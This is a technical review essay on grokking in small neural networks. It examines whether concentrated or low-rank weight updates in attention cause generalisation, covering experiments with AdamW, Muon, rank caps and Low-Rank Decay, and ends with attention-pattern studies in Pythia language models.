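The results for the other two operations were less clear. For subtraction, the leading directions peaked at three different frequencies and were no more concentrated than weaker directions from the same window. For a² + b², Xu tried five ways of grouping the inputs, and the strongest wave held only 10–15%. Xu suggests that the network combines addition and multiplication here, because including products of the two operations' waves raised the explained variance from about 4% to 16%. But the same products added about 10 percentage points for addition and for multiplication, so the gain is not specific to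 a² + b².

Even the addition result is weaker than Xu's reported 19-fold concentration suggests. That figure compares the peak of 40% with the 2% that each frequency would hold if the power were spread evenly. In pure noise, the strongest of 48 frequencies would hold about 9% on average, so the peak is a little over four times what chance would give. Xu also doesn't repeat the Fourier analysis with random directions. A network that has learned addition calculates with particular frequencies, and its response to almost any perturbation might contain them. One of the weaker directions also peaked at frequency 26. The published spectra come from a single random seed and were measured after the network had generalised, so they show how the trained network responds but not which weight changes produced the ability.

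The paper adds update windows for the two operations that never generalised despite weight decay, a comparison missing from the earlier work. The gap between the squares of the second and third singular values fell 40-fold on average in the successful runs but only 1.5-fold in the six failed ones. This would be good evidence that the update window distinguishes success from failure at the same weight decay, but the figures need checking. The factor compares an early value with one after grokking, which the failed runs never reached. The paper also places the one exceptional run, at step 41,700, among the failed operations, whereas the February paper describes it as a run without weight decay that eventually generalised.

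### Why removal hurts when small pushes do not

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* reports an apparent paradox on Dyck. After the network had generalised, pushing its attention weights along the leading direction barely changed its output probabilities (a KL divergence of at most 0.00005). But removing the two leading directions from the weights lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points on average, while removing two random directions changed it by less than 0.01 points in every trial. On SCAN, removing the leading directions lowered accuracy by 49 points in a network that had generalised and by 3 points in one that had only memorised.

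Xu's explanation is that the network depends on the orientation of the leading direction but not on movement along it. A simpler possibility, which the paper does not test, is that the network tolerates small movements along the direction but not much larger ones. Removing a direction from the weights also moves them along it, but much farther. For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the leading direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing that direction moves the weights to (0, 0).

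Weight decay makes something like this likely because it moves the weights straight towards zero, and at the onset it supplied nearly all the movement along the leading direction on both tasks. That direction therefore probably points largely along the weights themselves, and removing it erases much of what attention has learned. Removing two random directions takes away only about 0.4% of the length of a vector of 131,072 weights, so Xu's random trials match the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. A fairer control would be to move the weights an equal distance in a random direction, or to shrink them all by the same amount.

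Xu also switched off weight decay after the Dyck network had generalised. Accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when decay continued, although the weight vector ended up 2.6 times as long. But the network stored nesting depth differently, with a linear readout explaining 99% of the variance in depth without decay and 85% with it. The late movement driven by weight decay therefore changes the network's internal vectors, but the ability hardly depends on it.

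### Directions from gradients instead of updates

In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) corrects the earlier reading, arguing that update directions systematically miss the weight changes that form features.

Xu measured features using centroids, an idea from Walker and co-workers. An input's centroid here is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input, so it describes how the score would respond to small changes in the token vectors. Xu moved the attention weights slightly along a direction, measured the mean squared change in the centroids, and divided it by the median change for 20 random directions.

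For directions taken from AdamW updates, this ratio peaked at about 9 for addition and between 3 and 4 for subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². Replacing each update with the loss gradient at the same checkpoint raised the peaks to between 115 and 327. Xu describes this as a 30- to 100-fold increase, though the increase calculated from the published peaks is 23- to 94-fold. The measure squares the changes, so the centroids move about 5 to 10 times as far.

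The contrast was larger in a transformer that learned all four operations at once, with a shared body and a separate output layer for each. It reached at least 99% accuracy on every operation, but the update directions scored only 0.1–0.9, worse than random. Directions from each operation's own gradient scored 20–45.

Xu attributes the difference to four things that separate an AdamW update from the gradient of a task:

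- Momentum mixes in gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different.
- Per-weight scaling discards the relative sizes of the entries. A steady gradient of (10, 0.1) produces a step with two equal entries, which points about 44° away from it.
- Weight decay adds movement towards zero, whatever the task.
- Gradients from different tasks can cancel. If two tasks have gradients of (1, 5) and (1, −5), their sum is (2, 0), which leaves out the direction that matters most to both.

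Xu does not measure how much each of these contributes. The four-task comparison also changes two things at once, replacing updates with gradients and separating the tasks. Directions from the gradient of the combined loss would show which change matters, but Xu does not report them.

Gradients also score high partly by construction. With a window of one checkpoint, the leading direction is the current gradient, and its score for addition peaked at 648, which Xu calls "near-tautologically large". The chain rule builds both the loss gradient and the centroids from the same layer-by-layer derivatives, so a weight change that quickly changes the loss will usually change the centroids a lot too. Averaging over longer windows lowered the score to 212 with 20 checkpoints and 140 with 40.

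The untrained network already scored 20 with a window of one. The score was 63 at step 2,000 and 643 after the network had generalised and had little left to learn. The measure therefore identifies weight changes that affect the network's answers, but these are not necessarily the changes that created the ability.

### Training with only a few directions

Restricting the gradient during training is a more direct test. In the February study of modular arithmetic, Xu took the two leading path directions of each attention matrix from an earlier run, 16 in all. In new runs, Xu confined the gradient of the whole model to those directions from step 500 onward. None of the 12 runs, which covered four operations, generalised. Confining the gradient to 16 random directions in the full space of 290,000 weights also prevented grokking.

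We can infer little about attention from this. The learned directions contain only attention weights, so the embeddings, MLPs and output layer received no gradient. If weight decay still acted on them, they would have shrunk to about 8% of their size in another 2,500 steps.

Xu infers more from a partial version, which keeps the 16 directions at full strength and weakens the rest of the gradient. Cutting the rest to a quarter delayed grokking by 600–800 steps when the 16 directions were learned, but by less than 50 when they were random. Xu concludes that grokking needs access to the learned directions, but these runs kept those directions at full strength and weakened only the rest of the gradient.

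The random control could hardly have shown an effect, because almost the entire gradient lies outside 16 random directions. The intervention therefore multiplies nearly all of the gradient by the same factor, and AdamW's scaling then cancels that factor. With learned directions, the intervention tilts the attention gradients towards them, and this slowed grokking.

In April, Xu restricted only the attention weights and let the rest of the model train normally. The basis was either the three current leading directions or three random ones redrawn at every step. Xu projected either the gradient before AdamW processed it or, in a separate version, AdamW's finished update. The table shows the average step at which three seeds reached 98% test accuracy.

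| What the attention weights receive | Addition, gradient projected | Addition, update projected | Multiplication, update projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,358 | 3,342 | 3,208 |
| All but three learned directions | 3,300 | 2,758 | 2,942 |
| All but three random directions | 3,358 | 3,417 | 3,208 |
| Only three learned directions | 1,525 | 1,683 | 1,692 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 | 1,467 | 1,567 |

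Removing the three learned directions from the gradient made almost no difference. Removing them from the update seemed to help, but Xu treats this as an artefact, because AdamW's running averages still contain the full gradient in that version. The network did not need the leading directions to generalise in either version.

Studies of ordinary training have also found directions that dominate the gradient without being needed for progress. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that gradients soon concentrate in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply, and suggested that learning may happen mostly there. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to those directions, and removing them did not change how the loss fell. *BSFA* (2025) found that steps along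 the sharp directions mainly affect stability, while the size of the remaining steps determines how fast the network learns. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same division when several workers train separately and periodically average their weights. These sharp directions come from the curvature of the loss, not from a window of updates.

### Why did three random directions speed up grokking?

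Restricting the gradient to three directions made grokking 2.2 times faster when the directions were learned and 2.4 times faster when they were random. Xu concludes that the effect is "rank-specific, not direction-specific" and that most of the normal movement of the attention weights is redundant. This seems to contradict the February result, in which 16 directions were too few.

The two experiments restricted different things. In April the embeddings, MLPs and output layer could still learn, and three new random directions were drawn at each of 1,425 steps. Together these directions can span 4,275 dimensions, so the total change in the weights was not confined to three.

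Redrawing the directions makes a large difference in other networks too. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, trained image classifiers using 250 random directions. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network reached 80% accuracy with fixed directions, 94% with directions redrawn at every step and 98% with unrestricted training. On CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies were 21%, 44% and 52%.

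"Rank" is also misleading here, because a random direction in parameter space, split across eight attention matrices, gives each matrix a full-rank change. The random condition was therefore not a test of low-rank updates to a matrix.

The experiment with random directions probably tested attention that barely learns. The following estimates come from the experimental design, and Xu does not report them. Three random directions out of 131,072 retain about 0.5% of a vector's length, so projecting the finished update onto them made each step about 200 times shorter than usual. The steps also pointed in unrelated directions, so their total grew only with the square root of their number. After 1,467 steps, the attention weights would have moved less than a fifth of the length of a single ordinary step. They would have stayed almost exactly at their random starting values, yet the network generalised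 more than twice as fast.

If the gradient is projected first instead, AdamW's per-weight scaling restores the steps to roughly their usual length, provided ε is negligible. The scaling also moves the update out of the three chosen directions, and momentum mixes in directions from earlier steps. Each update is then mostly noise of normal size, plus normal weight decay. Only about 0.5% of each step would follow the true gradient, so 1,425 steps would make about as much progress along a steady gradient as seven ordinary ones.

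The argument is weaker for the learned directions, which let more of the gradient through. But of the nine paired runs behind the table, the network with learned directions was slower than the one with random directions in eight and tied with it in one, as one would expect if learning in the attention weights delays grokking on these tasks.

Freezing attention completely would test this, but Xu reports no such run. Xu also did not vary the number of directions, so we cannot yet say that the speed-up is specific to rank three. Weight decay was still necessary, since neither the unrestricted network nor the restricted ones generalised within 8,000 steps without it.

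The closest evidence comes from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026), which forced every head to attend equally to all tokens while the value and output weights kept learning. On addition modulo 113, all 10 seeds reached 100% test accuracy, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy instead of after a long delay. With learned attention, the same network took an average of 7,800 or 54,160 passes through the training data, depending on the learning rate.

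Equal attention suits addition because the order of the two numbers does not matter. When Yildirim trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, where order matters, equal attention still gave about 99% accuracy but no meaningful speed-up. Xu's restricted runs covered only addition and multiplication, where a random head that attends roughly equally to both numbers probably gives each enough weight. Subtraction would be a useful next test because order matters.

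### Muon spreads each update over every direction

Muon, an optimiser that some laboratories use to train large models, allows the opposite test. Researchers usually apply it to the attention and MLP matrices and leave the embeddings and output layer to AdamW. For each matrix, Muon computes the momentum and replaces all its nonzero singular values with about 1. For example, momentum with singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 becomes an update with four singular values of about 1, which raises the stable rank from 1.17 to about 4. If grokking depended on concentrated updates, Muon should slow it down.

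In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) found that, across several arithmetic tasks and a parity task, networks reached 95% accuracy after an average of 103 passes through the training data with Muon and 153 with AdamW.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon speeds up grokking. On addition modulo 97, a one-layer transformer first reached 95% accuracy at step 1,856 with Muon and 2,372 with AdamW, averaged over five seeds. Muon took 3,088 steps when it did not equalise singular values. Removing a separate scale factor that depends on the matrix's shape made no significant difference.

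More equal singular values were not always better, though. Muon equalises them by repeating an approximate calculation, normally five times. With only one repetition, the network first reached 95% at step 1,544, but it then lost accuracy and did not stay above that threshold until step 3,136 on average.

Muon's advantage also depends on the task and settings. It disappeared at Wang's highest learning rate when only the first crossing of 95% is counted. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps and failed in one of five runs, while AdamW took 5,850 and never failed. Wang attributes this to the scale factor and says both versions without it beat AdamW. The published averages support this only for the version with one repetition, which took 5,040 steps; the version with five took 6,230, slower than AdamW.

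The speed-up may come from Muon's steps staying the same size when the gradient shrinks, rather than from spreading the update over more directions. This could matter a great deal once a network has memorised its training data. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, measured step sizes in a network whose training loss had fallen to about 0.00000015. Muon's step size hardly varied with the gradient's size, while AdamW's steps for the embeddings and output layer shrank with it. Wang's version without equalising uses the raw momentum, so it loses both the equalising and the constant step size. Rescaling the raw momentum to the length of a normal Muon update would separate the two effects.

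Janati and colleagues also found that models grokked earlier with Muon, at a median of 5,400 steps compared with 8,300 for AdamW. The fastest runs were closer, at 5,400 steps for Muon and 6,300 for AdamW. All nine Muon settings they tried lost accuracy later, but so did four of the seven AdamW settings that had generalised.

In five failures that Janati and colleagues examined step by step, the immediate cause was AdamW's update to the output layer, not Muon's full-rank updates. Calculating the loss more accurately from step 6,000 onward prevented such failures in all five networks through the end of training at step 100,000, even though Muon kept updating the attention and MLP matrices.

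None of the three Muon studies reports the singular values of the total change in the attention weights. That change could still be concentrated in a few directions if successive full-rank steps largely cancel out in the others.

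## Does a fall in the rank of the weights cause the new ability or follow it?

The rank of a weight matrix can fall even if none of its updates is low-rank. Experiments on the rank of the weights therefore cannot confirm or refute claims about low-rank updates, such as Xu's three-direction updates, but they do test the related idea that a network generalises because its weights become simpler.

This idea gained support in 2024, when Yunis and co-workers reported that low-rank weights appear together with grokking. Their study is now a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. The effective rank of the weight matrices dropped along with the validation loss in both a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer MLP trained to classify handwritten digits. When the transformer trained on 30% of the sums without weight decay, neither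 drop occurred. Yunis and co-workers suggest that a network first memorises its training data, and that weight decay then lowers the rank of its weights, pushing it towards a general solution.

However, the transformer generalised without weight decay when 90% of the sums were available for training, and the effective rank still fell at the same time. This timing does not show whether the fall in rank caused the ability, resulted from it, or shared a cause with it.

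### What happens first

Mehendale and Chopra examined the timing more closely in 30 one-layer transformers, saving each network every 250 steps and tracking the input matrix of its MLP block. All 30 networks memorised the training sums within 250 steps, and 29 later grokked, starting between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

The steepest fall in rank came an average of 905 steps after the onset of the new ability, with a standard deviation of 506, however late the onset was. If rank had instead fallen at a fixed delay after memorisation, it would have fallen at about the same step in every run. This analysis starts at step 4,000, after weight decay has erased most of the random initial weights. In the 15 runs that Mehendale and Chopra trained after choosing this measure, the average delay was 850 steps.

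The fall starts before its steepest point, however. The table gives the average timing of several events in the 29 runs. The output count is the smallest number of singular directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values.

| Event | Steps relative to onset |
|---|---|
| General solution half formed | −1,966 |
| Effective rank starts to fall | −1,888 |
| Memorised answers half removed | −1,026 |
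| Output count half-way down | −862 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | +905 |

These averages have standard deviations of roughly 500 to 1,000 steps, so the order of neighbouring events is uncertain. But the fall in effective rank is clearly part of the transition. It began when test accuracy averaged 34%, and 37% of the fall came before the onset.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the rank does not start to fall before test accuracy rises, because in 28 of the 29 runs the fall began after accuracy had first reached 10% (guessing would give about 1%). Three of those 28 runs reached 10% only because of a brief fluctuation at step 500, and excluding them as uninformative leaves 25 of 26. However, in 25 of the 29 runs, the fall had already begun by the time accuracy reached 50%. The timing therefore rules out a fall in rank long before generalisation, but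 either could still influence the other while both are changing.

From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of the MLP input matrix fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that only memorised. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which could itself have slowed the fall. The seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, but its effective rank still fell by only 15%.

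Comparing networks with the same weight decay at the same step gives clearer evidence. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, the 29 networks that later succeeded needed an average of 73.5 directions to hold 99% of this matrix's sum of squares, and the one that failed needed 75. By step 12,500, the 20 networks past their onset needed about 32, the nine still approaching it needed 72, and the failed one needed 86. Training time and weight decay alone cannot explain this difference, although only one network failed.

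The fall can also continue long after the onset. Truong dates compression to when it is nearly complete, meaning that the effective rank of the embedding matrix has fallen 90% of the remaining way to its final level. This happened about 17,000–18,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90% in MLPs, and about 27,000 steps after in a transformer. Many of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers would have stopped training before reaching such a point. The low-rank weights that Yunis and co-workers saw at the transition may therefore have been far from their final rank.

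The architecture affects how much of the fall in rank comes before the ability. In one of Truong's transformers, 87% of the fall in the embedding's effective rank came before the onset. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, reduced this to 25%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, which had no layer normalisation, the figure was about 78%. All three figures include the early decay of the random weights.

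Truong's comparison used few random seeds, but it counts against the idea that falling rank produces the ability, at least for this matrix. The network with layer normalisation generalised when only a quarter of the fall in rank had happened. Truong suspected that normalisation delayed the fall by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and specified a test of this in advance. Rescaling only the embedded inputs should have reproduced the delay, but 90% of the fall was still complete by the time generalisation began. The delay must therefore come from some other part of layer normalisation.

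### Do the outputs depend on fewer directions?

Mehendale and Chopra measured the output count for the embedding, the output layer and both MLP matrices of their transformer. Three thousand steps before the onset, at 16% test accuracy, these matrices needed 27–53 directions each. They needed 11–17 at the onset and 8–13 by the end of training. In the failed network with the same weight decay, these matrices still needed 23–55.

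Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallisation. The embedding represents numbers mainly with waves of about four frequencies, and each frequency needs two directions, one for a cosine and one for a sine. This explains why the final number of directions is close to eight for every matrix except the MLP input matrix, which needs 13.

To see what the network was losing, Mehendale and Chopra used two measures from Nanda and co-workers. The first is the training loss when the outputs contain only the network's main frequencies. It falls as the general solution forms. The second is the training loss when those frequencies are removed from the outputs. It starts low, because the network can still produce memorised answers, and rises as those answers disappear.

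The general solution was half formed almost 2,000 steps before the onset. The memorised answers were half gone about 1,000 steps later, and the output count fell at nearly the same time. The narrowing therefore did not create the general solution. But the memorised answers could have interfered with it on unfamiliar sums, so removing them may have caused some of the later rise in test accuracy.

Weight decay could explain why effective rank fell fastest about 1,770 steps after the output count did. Once the network stops using a direction, that direction's singular value still takes time to shrink. Over 1,770 steps, weight decay alone would reduce it to 17% of its size. This explanation is inferred from the training settings, and Mehendale and Chopra did not test it.

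Their MLP, by contrast, only seemed to narrow. Its accuracy count fell after the onset because the margin between the correct and wrong answers had grown, while its output count stayed at about 122 of 128. This MLP spreads its first-layer weights over about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies, and its squared-error loss rewards reproducing all of them.

With a cross-entropy loss, which mainly requires the right answer to have the largest output, the MLP did narrow, but much later. It still needed about 120 directions just after the onset and ended at 70–81, depending on the learning rate. Raising its weight decay to match the transformer's did not make it narrow during the transition.

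The MLP shows that grokking does not require a fall in rank. When trained with squared error, it generalised while its effective rank was still close to the maximum. The rank began to fall about 6,400 steps later on average, and the fall came after the onset of generalisation in all 45 runs on three arithmetic tasks. Generalisation began at about step 12,700 with or without the usual weight decay. Similarly, one of Truong's MLPs reached about 99% test accuracy although its embedding never became low-rank.

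### Forcing the weights to have low rank

If a fall in rank caused grokking, a network with low-rank weights from the start might grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so that the rank of W can never exceed r. They did this separately for the transformer's embedding and its MLP input matrix, but not for any attention matrix.

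Writing W as a product changes how it learns even when r is large enough to impose no limit. In their MLP, this change alone moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,667. Capping the rank at 32 gave an onset at step 4,133, about 2.5 times as many steps as the factorised network took without a cap, so the cap itself slows grokking. The experiment needs this factorised full-rank control because the capped network still groks in a third of the steps the ordinary network takes, which would make the cap seem to help.

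Factorising W into A and B has at least two effects. Each factor scales the gradient of the other, which can speed up learning. Factorising also changes what weight decay penalises, as in Boncoraglio and colleagues' attention head. A singular value of 9 needs a value of about 3 in each factor, and the squares of these sum to 18, compared with 2 for a singular value of 1. Weight decay on A and B therefore penalises the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values, which favours low rank.

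The table gives the results for the transformer, with five runs per row. The mean onset includes only the runs that grokked.

| Matrix | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Mean onset | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None factorised | none | 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| MLP input | 128 (control) | 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
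| MLP input | 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 | – | 11.9% |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 | – | 13.7% |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and eight of the embedding, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. None of the caps clearly made the ability appear earlier. The lower averages under some caps are hard to interpret because they exclude the runs that failed.

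Capping the embedding was clearly harmful overall, since 15 of 20 capped runs failed and none of the five controls did. If the cap made no difference, all 15 failures would fall among the capped runs only about 0.5% of the time. The effect of each particular cap is less certain. A limit of 24 worked better than a limit of 32, probably by chance. For the MLP input matrix, the onset varied by several thousand steps between runs with the same settings, so five runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate speed-up.

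Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their caps support only the narrower conclusion that having fewer directions available from the start does not help. The matrices in the factorised controls also became low-rank, ending at an effective rank of 8–12 like the capped ones. The controls differed mainly in having extra directions to use during training. A network may need those directions to find the solution, even if it can later do without them. Testing whether the fall in rank itself matters would require preventing it, which the caps do not do.

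A second intervention avoids factorisation. Mehendale and Chopra added a nuclear-norm penalty to their ordinary MLP from the first step. At one strength, the penalty lowered the effective rank at step 11,500 to 78.5, compared with about 116 without it, and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to 16,200. Weaker penalties hardly changed the onset, and stronger ones stopped the network from learning. But this MLP's solution uses nearly all its directions, so penalising rank works against that solution.

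### Cases where pressure towards low rank helps

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that a nuclear-norm penalty can also produce grokking when used in place of weight decay. They trained an MLP with learned embeddings on 40% of the sums modulo 97. The network memorised these sums first and generalised later, and a stronger penalty or a higher learning rate shortened the delay. Their theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength.

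Penalising the absolute size of every weight worked in the same way, as did ordinary weight decay, so the benefit does not seem specific to low rank. Several kinds of regularisation can move a network away from a memorised solution.

The rank penalty matters more in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. Notsawo and colleagues used a 10-by-10 matrix of rank two with 70 known entries. Their model first fitted the known entries. The penalty then removed the model's surplus singular values, smallest first, and the missing entries were filled in correctly only after those values were gone. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001, each step subtracts about 0.00001 from a surplus singular value, so removing one of size 1 would take about 100,000 steps. Ordinary weight decay on the matrix was not enough, because it shrinks the entries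 without selecting the low-rank solution.

Weight decay does work if the model stores the matrix as a product of two factors. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows that weight decay then penalises the nuclear norm. In its experiment, the model fitted the known entries quickly and much later drifted to the true low-rank matrix, with the training loss still at zero. Here the fall in rank causes generalisation because the problem is set up so that the low-rank solution is the right one, which is not guaranteed in modular addition.

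### Low-Rank Decay on attention weights

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft from June 2026, is the most direct challenge to Mehendale and Chopra's conclusion. Li trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with a method that steadily lowers the rank of the attention and MLP matrices. With 40% of the sums used for training, the network passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while a second network with ordinary weight decay was still below 50%. In the first network, the rank of the query and key matrices had dropped from about 35 to 3 within the first 500 steps, while in the second it stayed at about 25.

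Li's transformers use query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key vector to a standard length before the head compares them. Doubling W_Q therefore has no effect on the attention pattern. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so it shrinks the matrix while leaving the ratios between those values unchanged. Once the network has memorised its training data and the loss gradient has almost vanished, decay can go on shrinking W_Q and W_K without changing what the heads compute.

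Low-Rank Decay instead subtracts the same amount from every singular value. For example, subtracting 0.9 from singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 leaves 5.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which lowers the effective rank from 2.97 to 1.85. This changes the relative strengths of the directions, so it can alter the attention pattern even when the loss gradient is zero. Unlike a cap, it also lets the gradient maintain or rebuild any direction the network needs.

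Li sets all the singular values of a copy of the current weight matrix to about 1, much as Muon does with its updates, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights. With this multiple, each step is as long as a step of ordinary weight decay at the same setting, so the two methods differ only in the direction of the decay. Across 11 training-set sizes and six decay strengths, models trained with Low-Rank Decay generalised over a wider range of settings than those trained with ordinary weight decay, especially when the training set contained 40–60% of the sums.

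The argument that weight decay has no effect applies only to the query and key matrices. Weight decay can still act on the MLP, where it may help remove memorised answers. As Li acknowledges, it can also affect the normalised matrices indirectly, because shrinking a matrix makes an optimiser step of a given length turn it through a larger angle.

The experiment does not isolate attention either. Low-Rank Decay also acted on the MLP matrices and, unlike ordinary weight decay, did not act on the embeddings. Lowering the rank of the MLP matrices or not decaying the embeddings might account for the faster grokking.

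The timing of the collapse doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well. Li explains why Low-Rank Decay should keep working after memorisation, but the rank collapsed within 500 steps, when the network may still have been memorising. The size of the collapse is also hard to explain. Li does not give the learning rate, but if it was 0.001, the strongest decay in the published comparison would subtract only about 2.5% of a typical singular value in 500 steps. The collapse was probably produced with much stronger settings, which anyone trying to reproduce it would need to know.

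The baseline may also be weak. The comparison tested ordinary weight decay only up to 0.05, while most of the grokking experiments described earlier used 1.0. Xu's two-layer transformers, trained on half of the addition sums with a weight decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, generalised at about step 2,900, roughly as early as Li's did with Low-Rank Decay. The architectures and amounts of data differ, so this comparison with Xu's results is rough.

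Li calls the measure "effective rank", but the formula is for stable rank, which falls whenever the leading direction grows. A random 128-by-128 matrix has a stable rank of about 32, so the matrices started out close to random. The weak directions also shrank. By the end of training, the singular values beyond about the tenth were roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the largest.

Li lists the lack of results from several random seeds as a limitation. This matters because onsets in Mehendale and Chopra's otherwise identical runs differed by a factor of three. Li also says that although the rank fell first, this does not establish that the fall caused the network to generalise.

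### Why the two interventions disagree

One difference is which matrices the researchers constrained. Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of the embedding or the MLP input matrix, while Li changed every attention and MLP matrix but not the embedding. Low rank could be harmful in the embedding, which supplies information to the whole network, and useful in the query and key matrices, where it might help a head ignore irrelevant differences between tokens. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer is poorly suited to testing this because its query matrices end up with four directions whether or not it groks.

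A rank cap also removes directions before the network has learned which ones it needs, while Low-Rank Decay weakens them gradually. But a gradual penalty does not always speed up grokking, since the nuclear-norm penalty delayed it in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP.

The choice of baseline may explain most of the disagreement. Mehendale and Chopra's factorised controls already combined strong weight decay with pressure towards low rank, and adding a cap did not help. Li's baseline had weaker decay, which could not reshape the normalised query and key matrices. Pressure towards low rank could therefore help a network abandon its memorised solution when it has little other pressure to do so, but be unnecessary when it already has enough. Notsawo and colleagues' results fit this reading, because several different penalties produced grokking in their MLP.

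A decisive experiment would vary only how the query and key matrices are trained, in a transformer with query-key normalisation and a task in which queries vary between inputs. All the networks would train identically until they had memorised the data. One group would then continue with ordinary weight decay on these two matrices and a second with Low-Rank Decay, with the same weight decay on all other weights. A third would keep the two matrices' singular values fixed, so that their rank could not fall, while still training their singular directions.

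If the third group generalised as early as the group with ordinary weight decay, the fall in rank would not be necessary for the ability. If it never generalised while the other two groups did, the fall would probably be part of the cause, provided that fixing the singular values did not hinder learning in some other way. The experiment needs all three groups because Low-Rank Decay could speed up grokking even if the fall was unnecessary. It would also need dozens of random seeds, because the onset varies so much between otherwise identical runs.

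## What has been found in language models during pretraining?

When a language model gains an ability during pretraining, some of its attention patterns change abruptly. Copying those patterns into an earlier checkpoint makes much of the ability appear sooner. Separate studies have measured the singular values of language models' weights and updates. No published study appears to have measured the rank of attention weight changes across the known onset of an ability.

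### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. They tested four abilities: repeating a string, finishing a word that occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, covering the initial weights, every power of two up to step 512, and every 1,000th step up to 143,000. If the final checkpoint gives the right answer, a binary search finds the first one that does. This assumes that a model never loses the ability, which the team checked. All ten seeds of the 160M and 410M models learned to repeat the test string, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the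 same size.

The team then tested whether attention patterns could explain the jump between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it.

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but give one head its later pattern. The head keeps its own value vectors.
3. Record how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat this for every head.
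4. Discard heads that are turning into attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. The team discarded a head if its attention to the first token had increased from every position in the prompt.
5. Take the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects and replace all their patterns at once.

Replacing the 16 patterns recovered most of the jump in probability, and replacing fewer recovered less. For the repeated string, the important heads included one that attends to the preceding token and one that attends to the token to be copied, as in an induction mechanism. In the task with two people, one head switched its attention from the wrong name to the right one.

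The largest model has 384 heads, so 16 heads are about 4% of the total. However, the team chose these heads because each had raised the probability on the same prompt, which makes some recovery likely. Choosing heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stronger test. Two prompts for the same copying task shared an average of six of their 16 heads, compared with one or two by chance, so some of the effect would probably carry over to another prompt.

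Synthetic tasks give clearer evidence about timing, because the correct attention pattern is known in advance. In the parity task, when each output depended on eight of the 16 input bits, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head let the network learn the task in under 1,000 steps.

The second task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The network had to infer the rule from earlier rows. With 512 cells per row, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. With the bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. In both tasks, the slow part was learning where to attend.

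### A sparse pattern need not come from a low-rank change

These experiments change attention patterns or scores, not weights, and they do not measure rank. A head's pattern can change while its own query and key weights stay the same, because its scores also depend on the token vectors it receives. If an earlier head starts copying information about the preceding token, an induction head in a later layer could suddenly attend to the matching token without any change to its own weights. Patching would identify the induction head as important, although the weight change happened elsewhere. Softmax can also turn steady growth in the weights into a sudden change in attention, so the timing of that change can be a misleading guide to when the weights changed.

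It is also hard to infer rank from a sparse attention pattern. Suppose each position in the parity task has its own vector, perpendicular to all the others. A single outer product can then make one output position attend to its three input bits. But a head that handled all 16 outputs could need up to 16 outer products, even though each row of its attention pattern would be just as sparse.

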